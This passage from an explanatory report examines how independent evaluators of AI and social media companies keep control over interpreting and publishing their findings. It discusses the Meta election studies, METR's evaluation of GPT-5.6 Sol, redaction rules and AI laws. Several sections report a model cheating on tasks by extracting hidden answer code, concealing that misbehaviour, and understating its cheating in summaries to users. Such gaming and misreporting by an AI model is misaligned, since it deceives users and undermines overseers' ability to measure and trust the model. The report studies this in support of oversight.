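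Meta invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe the project and comment publicly on how it worked. He watched 350 online meetings and two days of in-person meetings, more than 500 hours in total. He also conducted 41 interviews and had access to emails, drafts and the project's governing documents.

Wagner described the studies as rigorous, transparent and trustworthy, but did not think other researchers should copy the partnership, which he called "independence by permission". He explained why in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023).

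The outside researchers controlled the study designs, the interpretation and the framing of the papers. When they disagreed with Meta's staff about methods, they had the final say. But Meta could refuse a proposal on privacy or legal grounds. It let them test whether removing parts of Facebook reduced harm, but it would not let them invent new features to test whether these made users less hostile or better informed.

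They also had no direct access to data on individual users. Academics who work with social media companies often get such access by becoming temporary employees. These researchers refused payment to avoid a conflict of interest. That made them more dependent on Meta's staff, because they had to check the company's code and watch its employees run analyses on a shared screen.

Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer questions truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer information. The academics once asked for data on which users followed each other, and Meta refused. After the journal Science accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said the academics could have used network data after all, and explained that another paper in the project was using a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding or a sign that Meta was withholding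 information.

Meta also influenced which papers came first. Its researchers expected the experiments to show the smallest effects, and recommended finishing those papers before the others. This made practical sense because experiments are quicker to analyse than studies that combine several kinds of data. The team could have started with its broad study of how information spread on Facebook, but that would have taken longer. With the experiments first, the early headlines suggested that Facebook had done little political harm. The order of the papers could affect what the public first heard without any change to the papers themselves.

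The agreement didn't give the academics control over Meta's publicity. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the papers added to research showing little sign that Meta's platforms alone caused harmful polarisation. He also said the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence". Wagner thought some of Clegg's claims went beyond the evidence. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers, but Stroud and Tucker objected strongly and Meta waited. They had also hired their own press team and would not let Meta's press team help decide how to describe the findings.

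### Emergency changes during the experiment

In September 2024, Science published a letter by Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, about the experiment with feeds that showed the newest posts first. They pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's normal feed during the study. Meta called these changes "break-glass" measures and used them to limit false claims about election fraud. The paper on the experiment had not reported them, although the researchers had used the normal feed as their comparison.

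The original paper found that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the normal feed. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during the period when the emergency changes could have affected it. Some of the normal feed's apparent advantage may therefore have been temporary.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If untrustworthy sources made up 10% of the newest-first feed, the paper's result implies that they made up 5.9% of the normal feed, or 41% less. Without a 24% reduction, their share of the normal feed would have been about 7.8%, or 22% less than in the newest-first feed. That correction is probably too large, because the experiment began on 24 September and the reduction began in early November. If the reduction applied to only 51 of the experiment's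 91 days, the difference between the feeds would be about 32%.

The calculation suggests that the normal feed would still have shown less untrustworthy content, but by a smaller margin than the paper reported. The numbers are only illustrative, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and Bagchi and colleagues could not establish exactly when each change took effect. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, found public descriptions of just 12 of the 63 measures, and Meta had withdrawn some of those by early December.

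The original researchers replied that their conclusions were still valid. They had compared the new feed with the algorithm Facebook used at the time, and had warned in their paper that a different algorithm might give different results. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Wagner agreed that Facebook had announced changes publicly, but said the researchers had not discussed them much. He added that the episode did not help Facebook's standing with people looking for things it had hidden.

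The researchers' defence is fair for the comparison they made, but the abstract left readers to assume that the normal feed was running as usual. The outside academics bear some responsibility, since they could have asked how the publicly announced measures affected their experiment. But Meta was better placed to notice the problem, because 12 of the paper's authors were its employees and it knew the dates of all 63 changes.

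The academics had registered their plan in advance, but nothing required Meta to register changes to its algorithm. More generally, Bagchi and colleagues argued, a company that knows when researchers are studying it could temporarily improve its product. There is no evidence that Meta did this, and it had an obvious reason to act against false claims about the election. But registering a plan in advance can't protect a study if the sponsor can change the system under test without the researchers recording it.

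### What could an AI evaluator obtain by contract?

The three arrangements kept companies away from the conclusions to different degrees, and they depended on different sources of power.

| Question | Health Effects Institute | NTSB | Election studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The EPA and vehicle makers, in roughly equal shares | The US government | Meta, but it does not pay the outside researchers |
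| Who chooses the questions? | The Research Committee, after hearing from sponsors and others | The NTSB | The academics and Meta, which can refuse some experiments |
| Who holds the data? | The researchers | The companies at first, but the NTSB can demand it | Meta |
| Who writes the conclusions? | The researchers, with a separate commentary by the Review Committee | The NTSB | The academics have the final say, with Meta employees as co-authors |
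| What may the company say before release? | It may suggest topics but has no part in reviewing results | It may propose findings privately, but not discuss the evidence in public | It may comment on drafts and remove confidential or personal information |

The NTSB's legal powers are the hardest part of its arrangement for an AI evaluator to copy. The board can still demand a company's records after expelling it from an investigation for breaking the rules, but an evaluator that expelled a developer would lose access to the developer's model.

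A contract could still divide the work as the NTSB does. The developer would provide evidence and correct factual errors, while the evaluator alone would write the analysis. If the developer disagreed, the evaluator would publish the developer's objections in full beside the report. This would address much of a developer's reasonable concern about misinterpretation without giving it a right to edit.

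The parties could also agree not to publish their accounts until each had seen the other's. That would have let the Hugging Face investigators respond to OpenAI's report. Developers would need an exception for urgent warnings, since they can't wait weeks to tell customers about a security flaw.

An evaluator that wants mixed funding needs funders besides the developer, ideally ones with different interests. Koivula and Tlaie's pooled assessment fund would not fully reproduce the balance at the Health Effects Institute if AI companies supplied nearly all the money, because those companies might all prefer lenient evaluations even though they compete for customers. Governments or foundations would have to provide a large share.

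A separate review is easier to arrange. An evaluator could ask two outside experts who had no part in the tests to publish a commentary with its report. They would need to see the confidential evidence, so the evaluator should get the developer to agree before starting work. The Harvard reanalysis shows how useful such access can be even when the public never sees the records. The outside experts would also check the evaluator, which may have its own reasons to exaggerate or play down a danger.

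An evaluator can adopt a fixed analysis plan without much help from the sponsor, but the contract should also require the developer to record every change to the model, its instructions and its safeguards during the study. For example, suppose an evaluator sends 40 harmful requests a day for 30 days to a model from Halden, the invented developer, and Halden switches on a temporary filter after ten days.

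| Period | Requests | Harmful answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 10, without the filter | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Days 11 to 30, with the filter | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| Whole study | 1,200 | 56 | 4.7% |

If Halden removes the filter after the study, customers will use a model that gives harmful answers to 10% of such requests, not the 4.7% in the report. With a record of the change, the evaluator can report both rates and explain which applies to the product on sale. Halden may have good reasons to install a filter during the study, so the contract can allow changes but needs to require a record of them.

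An outside observer is also feasible, and would not need access to the model's internal design. The observer could sign a confidentiality agreement, attend meetings and read the drafts and comments. The contract would need to let the observer publish a verdict without the developer's approval. In the Hugging Face investigation, an observer could have told readers what kinds of changes to tone and emphasis OpenAI had requested. An observer would be less likely to discover evidence that the company never mentioned. Even after more than 500 hours, Wagner could not tell whether Meta's researchers had held anything back.

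None of these terms would require a developer to accept another study. Meta had no comparable partnership for the 2024 election, according to Jackson, and had made its platforms harder for academics to study. An AI evaluator could ask for a contract that covers the developer's next two or three major models, with the same access and publication terms for each.

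## How are published findings misread or selectively quoted, and what reduces this?

Even an evaluator with full control over its report can't control how other people describe the findings. Some readers will honestly misunderstand them. Researchers sometimes contribute to misreadings by claiming more than their data support. Sponsors and their critics may quote only the sentences that support their side. A contract can limit what the researchers and the sponsor say, but it doesn't bind critics or journalists.

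Medical researchers use the word "spin" for wording that makes a result look better than the data justify. For example, an abstract might dwell on a minor benefit because the main comparison failed. Spin could explain Cochrane's finding that conclusions matched results less often in company-funded studies.

### Three estimates for one model

METR (2026) gave three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon in its June 2026 evaluation. This is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimates differ in how METR treated tasks on which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

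| How METR treats cheating | Estimate (95% confidence interval) | A headline the number permits |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, which is its standard rule | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | New AI model manages a day and a half of work |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | AI can now do nearly two weeks of work |
| As success | Over 270 hours | AI can now do nearly seven weeks of work |

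Each of these invented headlines would mislead even though its number comes straight from METR's post, because METR did not consider any of the estimates robust. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The 11.3-hour figure looks safest because it follows METR's usual rule, but under that rule METR treats a model that cheated on a task as unable to do it honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true.

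METR did believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, but it based this on other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI.

Several specialist outlets handled the numbers well. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) put the main problem in its title. R&D World gave all three estimates and quoted METR's statement that none was robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* is blunter but accurate. The full headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* ends "more than any model before it", which slightly overstates the finding, because METR had compared the model only with public models it had evaluated using the same software.

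Readers can also misunderstand the unit, the time horizon. A METR post (2026) by one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors lists common mistakes. Some people think the horizon is how long an AI can work on its own, although AI usually finishes these tasks much faster than a person would. Others think a four-hour horizon means they can hand over any four-hour job, when the model would fail about half of them. The measure depends heavily on the type of work. Horizons for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. A headline about seven weeks of work would therefore combine an unreliable number with a unit that many readers misunderstand.

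### OpenAI's account of the evaluation

On the day METR published its post, OpenAI summarised it in one paragraph of the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI labelled the paragraph as its own summary and linked to METR's text. Two weeks later, it repeated the paragraph in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Subject | METR's post | OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model cheated | More than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software | At an "unusually high" rate |
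| Task length | Three estimates, none of them robust | No estimates, but a statement that METR did not consider the result robust |
| Hiding misbehaviour | The model concealed some of its misbehaviour | Not mentioned |
| Reasons for the cheating | Prompts and the wording of tasks can affect the rate | OpenAI suggests better instruction following and training for persistence |
| Grounds for thinking that the model would not fully automate AI research | Other benchmark scores and the long-term trend | Other evaluation results and OpenAI's incident reports |
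| Value as public oversight | Not robust formal oversight | Not mentioned |

OpenAI reported the cheating and the failed measurement, the two facts most readers would want to know. It left out the numbers, including the 270 hours, which it could have quoted to boast. That was reasonable, since METR trusted none of the numbers.

The missing point about concealment matters more, because a model that cheats openly is easier to supervise than one that hides it. OpenAI's July card does cover concealment elsewhere, including a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the model often downplayed or left out its cheating when it summarised its work for users. But someone who reads only the paragraph on METR will not learn that METR also noticed concealment.

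OpenAI's explanation for the cheating is also open to question. METR's definition of cheating includes using methods that a task doesn't allow, and a model that does this is hardly following instructions better. OpenAI may have meant, plausibly, that the model pursues the main instruction so persistently that it ignores the task's limits. The explanation starts with "We believe", so a careful reader can tell that it is OpenAI's, but it would be clearer outside a summary of someone else's findings.

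Critics can be selective as well. OpenAI estimated that in about 0.25% of a sample of its employees' coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol would do something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI called such rates low. Transformer restated the figure as 1 in 400 and asked readers to imagine the model uploading sensitive data to unapproved services or making up research results. Both descriptions fit the number. A company that ran 10,000 such tasks a week would see about 25 incidents, which is worth worrying about, but Transformer chose two alarming examples from a broad category.

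Transformer also quoted METR's view that it was reassuring that this misbehaviour had been detected, then offered a finding by Apollo Research as a possible complication. It didn't mention METR's own similar warning that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to evade detection. Readers would therefore think METR was more complacent than it was.

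### The trial of experienced developers

METR's best-known result shows how a narrow finding can spread without mention of its limits. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks they needed to do, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers finished 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

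Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Economics experts had predicted a time saving of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Becker and colleagues warned readers not to conclude that AI tools were useless in other settings, or that later models would fail to speed up the same developers. Their results were consistent with large gains on small new projects, or for programmers working on unfamiliar code.

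News coverage did not always give these warnings as much prominence as the result. Fortune described the 16 developers but said the research challenged "the dominant narrative of AI driving a workplace efficiency boost". A study of experienced programmers provides little evidence about accountants, or even about programmers in their first year at a company.

### How METR chose its headline

A month after publishing the trial, METR (2025) explained that it had put a great deal of thought into the title of the main graph because it expected people to share the graph widely and thought that most viewers might look at nothing else.

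METR considered titling its paper "Developers Overestimate Speedup". The evidence for overestimation was stronger than the evidence for a slowdown, because the gap between what developers believed and what happened was large, while the confidence interval for the slowdown came close to zero. METR also thought the overestimation was more likely to hold in other settings. But it chose a title based on "AI Slows Down Developers", because the slowdown was a real measured effect. Many of its staff thought AI was advancing quickly, and METR worried that playing down a result that conflicted with this view would mislead people if the view was wrong.

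METR then put as much context as it could into the title and subtitle, a lesson from its earlier paper on time horizons. Many people thought that paper was about all tasks, but it covered only software tasks that a computer can score. The paper discussed this limit at length, but METR later wished it had been clearer in places such as the blog post.

The title was defensible, though the alternative would probably have caused less confusion. The finding that people misjudge how much AI helps them is less likely to become outdated with each new model. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects they had its earlier findings about perceived and actual gains in mind.

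### Opposite misreadings of the follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect.

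METR called these data "only very weak evidence" for how much AI's effect had grown. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The experiment was therefore missing many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thought the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates.

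Some posts nevertheless presented the follow-up as clear evidence of an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026) warned readers about them in *METR's developer productivity research*.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, made the opposite mistake. It said the follow-up left the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged", when the estimate had moved from 19% slower to 18% faster. METR's notation probably caused the error. METR treats time saved as a negative number and reported "a speedup of -18%", which a reader could easily take for an 18% slowdown. The review also quoted METR's doubts about the data, so the misreading looks honest. METR could have prevented it by writing "18% faster".

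### Limits beside the result

The easiest way for researchers to reduce misreading is to state a result's main limit in the same sentence or title as the result. METR (2025) did this in a progress report, where it called the result a "snapshot" of early-2025 AI in one setting directly after giving the 19% figure.

Press coverage of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that some caveats get reported more readily than others. Transformer, The Decoder and R&D World all reported METR's view that its numbers were unreliable, and so did OpenAI. The model had spoiled the test by cheating, which made a good story. A caveat such as "this applies to experienced developers on large projects" is much duller and easier to leave out of a headline. These are only a few articles, mostly from technology outlets, so they are weak evidence about newspapers in general.

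### Analysis plans fixed in advance

Researchers can often choose among many methods after seeing the results. A fixed plan, like the one in the Facebook and Instagram studies, prevents this. In March 2026, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative models could lower recent 50% time horizons by up to 35%. If that also applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, its time horizon could fall from 11.3 hours to about 7.3. In the developer trial, a simple comparison of average times gave a slowdown of 34%. Becker and colleagues reported 19% because they adjusted for task difficulty, as the tasks on which developers could use AI were slightly harder.

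METR already had a standard rule for cheating, so no one could accuse it of inventing one to make GPT-5.6 Sol look weak. But if it had followed the rule mechanically and reported only 11.3 hours, readers would not have known that the measurement had failed. A good plan would therefore name one main analysis and a few alternatives, require the researchers to publish them all, and let them say that none is reliable. A reader could still quote one of the numbers alone.

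### A published response and simultaneous release

A sponsor that expects a report to be misread can publish a response alongside it. OpenAI's theory about persistence would fit well in such a response, under OpenAI's name, and METR could reply to it.

The developer trial produced a useful exchange of this kind, although no sponsor was involved. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, argued that the trial mainly showed how long it takes to learn to use AI tools well, noting that the one developer with more than 50 hours' experience with the main tool had worked faster with AI. Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, replied that some studies had found speedups among developers with similar or less experience. Willison published Rush's points alongside his own so readers could weigh both. But a company's response might get far more attention than the report, and a small evaluator may not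 have the staff to answer it quickly.

Simultaneous release prevents either side from shaping public opinion before the other has published. METR's post and OpenAI's first card appeared on the same day, and Transformer drew on both. But this doesn't make either account accurate. Simultaneous release works better if each side can read the other's text a few days earlier. If METR had a right to see OpenAI's paragraph beforehand, it could have asked for a mention of concealment.

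### Quotation rules and a right to correct

Companies like to quote outside evaluators in their publicity. METR described its observations of GPT-5.6 Sol as "a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment". If an advertisement printed only those words, they would sound like METR's approval of the model. OpenAI's summary did not use them. A contract could forbid the company from quoting fragments as endorsements, or require it to include the evaluator's main caveats with any quotation.

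A sponsor could easily evade such a clause by paraphrasing, and it would not have changed OpenAI's summary, which contains almost no quotation. The clause also shouldn't restrict journalists or critics, who haven't signed it. An evaluator that tried to control how they quoted its work would be claiming the same power over interpretation that it objects to a sponsor having.

A right to correct the sponsor publicly covers paraphrases as well as quotations. METR would not have needed OpenAI's approval to point out that the summary omitted concealment, because METR's own post had already made the subject public. If OpenAI had misdescribed an incident that was still confidential, METR would have needed approval to publish the details that showed the error. A better contract would let the evaluator correct any public statement about its work without approval, as long as it did not reveal specified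 secrets.

Many people who see a company's mistaken summary of an evaluation will never see the correction. The evaluator's right to correct the summary publicly is still useful, because a company that knows it can be contradicted has a reason to check its summary before publishing.

### Can fear of misreading justify a veto?

Sponsors have good reason to fear misreading, since it happened repeatedly in these cases. This justifies a right to comment on drafts, because a developer may know which number reporters will pick out. For example, the developer could reasonably have asked METR to put its doubts about GPT-5.6 Sol next to the 11.3-hour figure. The risk of misreading also justifies a published reply, because no evaluator can foresee every misunderstanding.

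A veto is much harder to defend. Suppose a company selling AI coding tools had paid for the developer trial and could block its publication. The company could have argued that people would wrongly apply the result to all programmers, and that newer tools would do better. It would have been right about the first, and METR thinks it would probably have been right about the second. But blocking the study would have left developers believing that AI saved them 20% of their time on work it had actually slowed down, and that false belief would have suited the company.

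METR considered giving the slowdown less prominence, a much milder step than a veto, but decided against it partly because it might be wrong about which lesson readers ought to draw. A sponsor can be wrong in the same way, and it also has money at stake. Nearly any finding can be misread, so a veto based on the risk of misreading would have no clear limit.

The best argument for a veto is that some misreadings cause harm before anyone can correct them. A hospital might switch off a useful AI system because of an alarming headline about a different version. A fixed delay of a few days would give the developer time to warn customers and prepare a clear explanation, without letting it suppress the finding.

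An evaluator may also decide for itself that a number is too weak to publish. METR could have described the problems with its second experiment and left out the 18% and the 4%. That would have avoided the posts about a productivity boost and the mistake in the review, but readers would have had no figures for judging how weak the evidence was.

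## What do standards and laws say must be published, and what may be withheld?

Sponsors can't justify a veto by arguing that readers might misunderstand a finding. But some information, such as instructions for making a weapon, can do harm even when readers understand it perfectly, so standards for evaluators and recent AI laws allow some withholding. They differ in who decides what to remove and in how much the public learns about what was removed.

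### Five grounds for withholding

Five kinds of information can justify withholding part of a report, but a measure much narrower than a veto can usually protect each of them.

| Information | Narrow measure | What the evaluator can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous technical detail, such as steps for making a weapon | A public summary, with the full results going to a government body in confidence | The score, its margin of error, and how experts wrote and checked the test |
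| A security weakness that the developer has not fixed | A delay with a fixed end date | The fact that a safeguard failed, and later an account of why |
| Personal data, such as names in a user's conversation | Redaction of identifying details | The rest of the conversation |
| Trade secrets, such as a training method | Redaction, with a statement on whether it matters | The conclusion and the kind of evidence behind it |
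| Test questions that developers could train on | Keeping most of the questions private | A few sample questions and the overall results |

For dangerous detail and test questions, these measures follow the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series of posts by members of an international network of government AI institutes. Its starting principle is that evaluators should publish as much as they safely can. If a test contains detailed answers about biological weapons, for example, they should explain how they built and checked it, and perhaps add invented examples. They can send ways to bypass a model's safeguards to the developer or a government institute, but should keep them out of public reports.

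If a developer alone decided what counts as dangerous, it could apply the label to any embarrassing failure. SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help people misuse biology, instead checks material against an existing list of things that models should refuse to provide, or consults academics, civil society groups and governments.

Delaying publication makes sense only while someone is using the time to fix the weakness. If a developer has done nothing after two months, users are still exposed without knowing it, and attackers may find the weakness too. Some weaknesses have no complete fix, because people keep finding new wordings that get past a model's safeguards. In those cases, the evaluator can publish how often the safeguard failed and still withhold the wordings that worked.

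Withholding personal data is less disputed, because a name in a transcript rarely affects the conclusion. If other details would still identify the person once the name is removed, the evaluator can paraphrase the passage and let an outside reviewer check the original, much as Harvard let outsiders check its confidential air pollution data.

Trade secret claims are harder to judge, because the developer knows best which details are valuable and also gains most from exaggerating their value. The developer can often give a range instead of an exact figure. If an evaluator's argument depends on the fact that a new model was trained with 3.2 times as much computing power as the last one, publishing "between two and five times" would give readers most of what they need and reveal much less to rivals.

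Test questions differ from the other four because the evaluator may need to hide them from the developer as well as the public, as in Google's pilot with AVERI. The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends withholding a large proportion of the questions, because a developer could use published questions to generate similar ones for training. The private questions can then serve as a check, as Epoch planned to do with 50 withheld solutions for FrontierMath.

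### Who publishes the findings?

The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include evaluation organisations such as SecureBio, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations in a standard called AEF-1. Kalkar and colleagues cite a version updated in December 2025. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, AEF-1 calls for sufficient access, computing power and time, and for evaluators to have autonomy over scope, methods and how results are presented. Autonomy over presentation matters most for control over interpretation because it covers requests like the one from Halden, the invented developer, to move a worrying figure to an appendix.

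SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has explained how it applies the standard. SecureBio controls the analysis, interpretation and writing of its public reports. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It has done this for tests of unreleased models, including GPT-5.5. But it has not promised to publish every assessment, so readers can't assume that an unpublished assessment went well.

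*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how the Forum's member companies use outside assessors and does not claim to set a standard. It calls for comprehensive reporting of results and openness about their limits, but not for publishing the results, so a company could follow its advice and still keep every assessment private. Its list of future work includes protocols for sharing findings while protecting commercially sensitive information.

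Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see much more than evaluators usually do, but would give the public less of the report. The company's board, relevant executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted one. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. At a minimum, outsiders would learn the audit's scope, its conclusions and how much confidence it supports.

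This is a reasonable trade if a company would otherwise refuse to show the auditor its training records or the minutes of its release decisions. But a summary can leave out the most useful part of an assessment. METR, for example, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but criticised the evidence for it, and a summary of only the scope and conclusion would have omitted that criticism. An auditor would have to refuse to call such a summary fair, even if that risked annoying its client.

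The government institutes have also published guidance for evaluators. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, covers automated tests of models but not the interpretation of results. It describes preregistration as best practice, including drafting and approving the report of results before testing starts. An evaluator that did this would have a record of which results it had planned to put first, which it could compare with any changes the developer later requested.

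The Canadian post comes closer to a disclosure rule. Under its principles, evaluators should publish the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainties, and any conflict of interest. But these principles are voluntary, and UK AISI, reporting on discussions among evaluators, described what evaluators should share as still an open question.

### Who decides on redactions?

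The documents differ more on redaction, and only the auditing proposal provides for an outsider to settle disagreements.

| Document | Who publishes? | What may they remove? | Who settles a dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | The evaluator | Dangerous material and protected intellectual property, but not unfavourable findings | SecureBio names nobody |
| Frontier Model Forum report | No rule | No rule, though it expects confidentiality agreements | Nobody |
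| Auditing proposal | The company, with the auditor confirming that the summary is fair | Sensitive details | An arbitrator or, once one exists, a standard-setting body |
| Canadian guidance for the international network | The evaluator | Dangerous data, methods of attack and test questions | Nobody |

The Canadian list does not include trade secrets, partly because it covers how evaluations are designed rather than what a developer reveals to an evaluator. A company would be taking a large risk if it gave outsiders its training records on those terms alone.

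SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential business information. Developers can't use this review to hide poor performance, and SecureBio tells readers whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. METR does much the same in its redaction summary statements. This works well when both sides agree about what is confidential. If they disagree, the evaluator can either publish anyway and risk a lawsuit or the loss of future access, or accept the redactions.

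An arbitrator would give the evaluator another option. Suppose Halden wants to remove the sentence "The monitor reads only one in every 20 of the agent's actions," saying that attackers could exploit it, but the evaluator thinks Halden is embarrassed. An arbitrator who had seen the evidence might instead allow "The monitor reads a small minority of the agent's actions," which tells customers about the weakness without giving attackers the number.

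Brundage and colleagues want such disputes resolved without significantly delaying the audit. They also want the final record to include the company's objections where appropriate and show how the auditor dealt with them. But an arbitrator needs technical knowledge, permission to see the secret information and no stake in the outcome, and few people who understand the newest models meet the last condition. The parties would also have to agree on the arbitrator before a dispute arose.

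Under the auditing proposal, if a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would count the refusal against it (an "adverse inference"), as financial auditors sometimes do. The company could then no longer improve its report by hiding its worst records, though it could still complain to an arbitrator that its reason was good.

### What an assurance level tells the reader

Two published conclusions can have the same wording but rest on very different evidence, a problem that redaction rules don't address. Brundage and colleagues would therefore have each audit report include one of four assurance levels, which indicate how far the auditor had to trust the company. The auditing proposal's cost estimates are very uncertain.

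| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests and the company's own statements, over weeks or a few months | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Mostly direct evidence, over several months | Long-running concealment, or problems in areas it did not sample | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Full access, with monitoring over several years | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
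| 4 | Checks designed to work even if a powerful organisation tries to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose an auditor writes, "We found no sign that Halden trained its model to hide its reasoning." At level 1, the auditor may be relying on little more than the word of Halden's staff. At level 2, the auditor would have looked at training records itself, though Halden might have withheld some.

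Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for advanced AI. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 3, an oversight body would receive unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself, and the money would have to come from outside the company. The public would still depend on others to read the full text, but at least one of those readers would have had no part in writing it.

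### Duties to be assessed and duties to publish

None of these documents binds a company that hasn't agreed to it. A law can, but it may require a company to accept an outside assessment without requiring anyone to publish the result, or require a company to publish its own test results without letting outsiders run tests. If Halden had to send an annual audit to a regulator, its customers would know that the audit had happened but not what the auditor found. If Halden had to post only a summary of its own tests, customers couldn't tell whether anyone outside the company had checked its claims.

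The European Union does more to require assessment than publication. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't comply. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

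Under the code, signatories include any available reports from external evaluators in the documents they send to the EU's AI Office, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. The evaluators are supposed to keep control over publishing their findings. Signatories have to publish only a summary of their own report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. An evaluator that has signed a strict non-disclosure agreement may therefore still be unable to publish its findings.

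The code also asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They propose three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers. At the middle level, they see some of its internal workings and substantial information about it, and at the highest they have full access to both. A company could plausibly call any of these appropriate. The time evaluators get also varies, from less than a week for Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 to more than 20 working days for some outside assessments.

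California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new advanced model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require companies to use outside evaluators, so a developer can comply by truthfully stating that none took part.

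SB 53 has an unusually clear redaction rule. Developers may remove information from the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and they must keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That could apply to a company that badly misdescribed an evaluator's findings on such a risk, but probably not to one that merely chose the most flattering accurate sentence.

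New York's RAISE Act, which largely follows California's approach, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it does not cover reports published in 2026. Illinois SB 315 provides for independent audits starting in 2028. Such audits would fill the main gap in California's law. How much the public learned from them would depend on who received the audit reports and whether the companies could redact them.

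### Pledges and the White House accord

Companies have also made promises that no law requires. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. By December both companies had begun to act on this, OpenAI with its four assessors and Anthropic with Accenture.

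A company that promises to host evaluators comes close to accepting a duty to be assessed, though it can withdraw the promise. The promise doesn't cover publication, which still depends on each contract, so two companies could both keep it and leave the public with very different amounts of information. Apollo's contract lets it explain the limits of its work at OpenAI, while Anthropic has reserved a right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before.

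On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. An external auditor would be a useful addition at companies without one, but if the auditor reports only to the board, customers and researchers can't read its findings.

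### Companies' security objections

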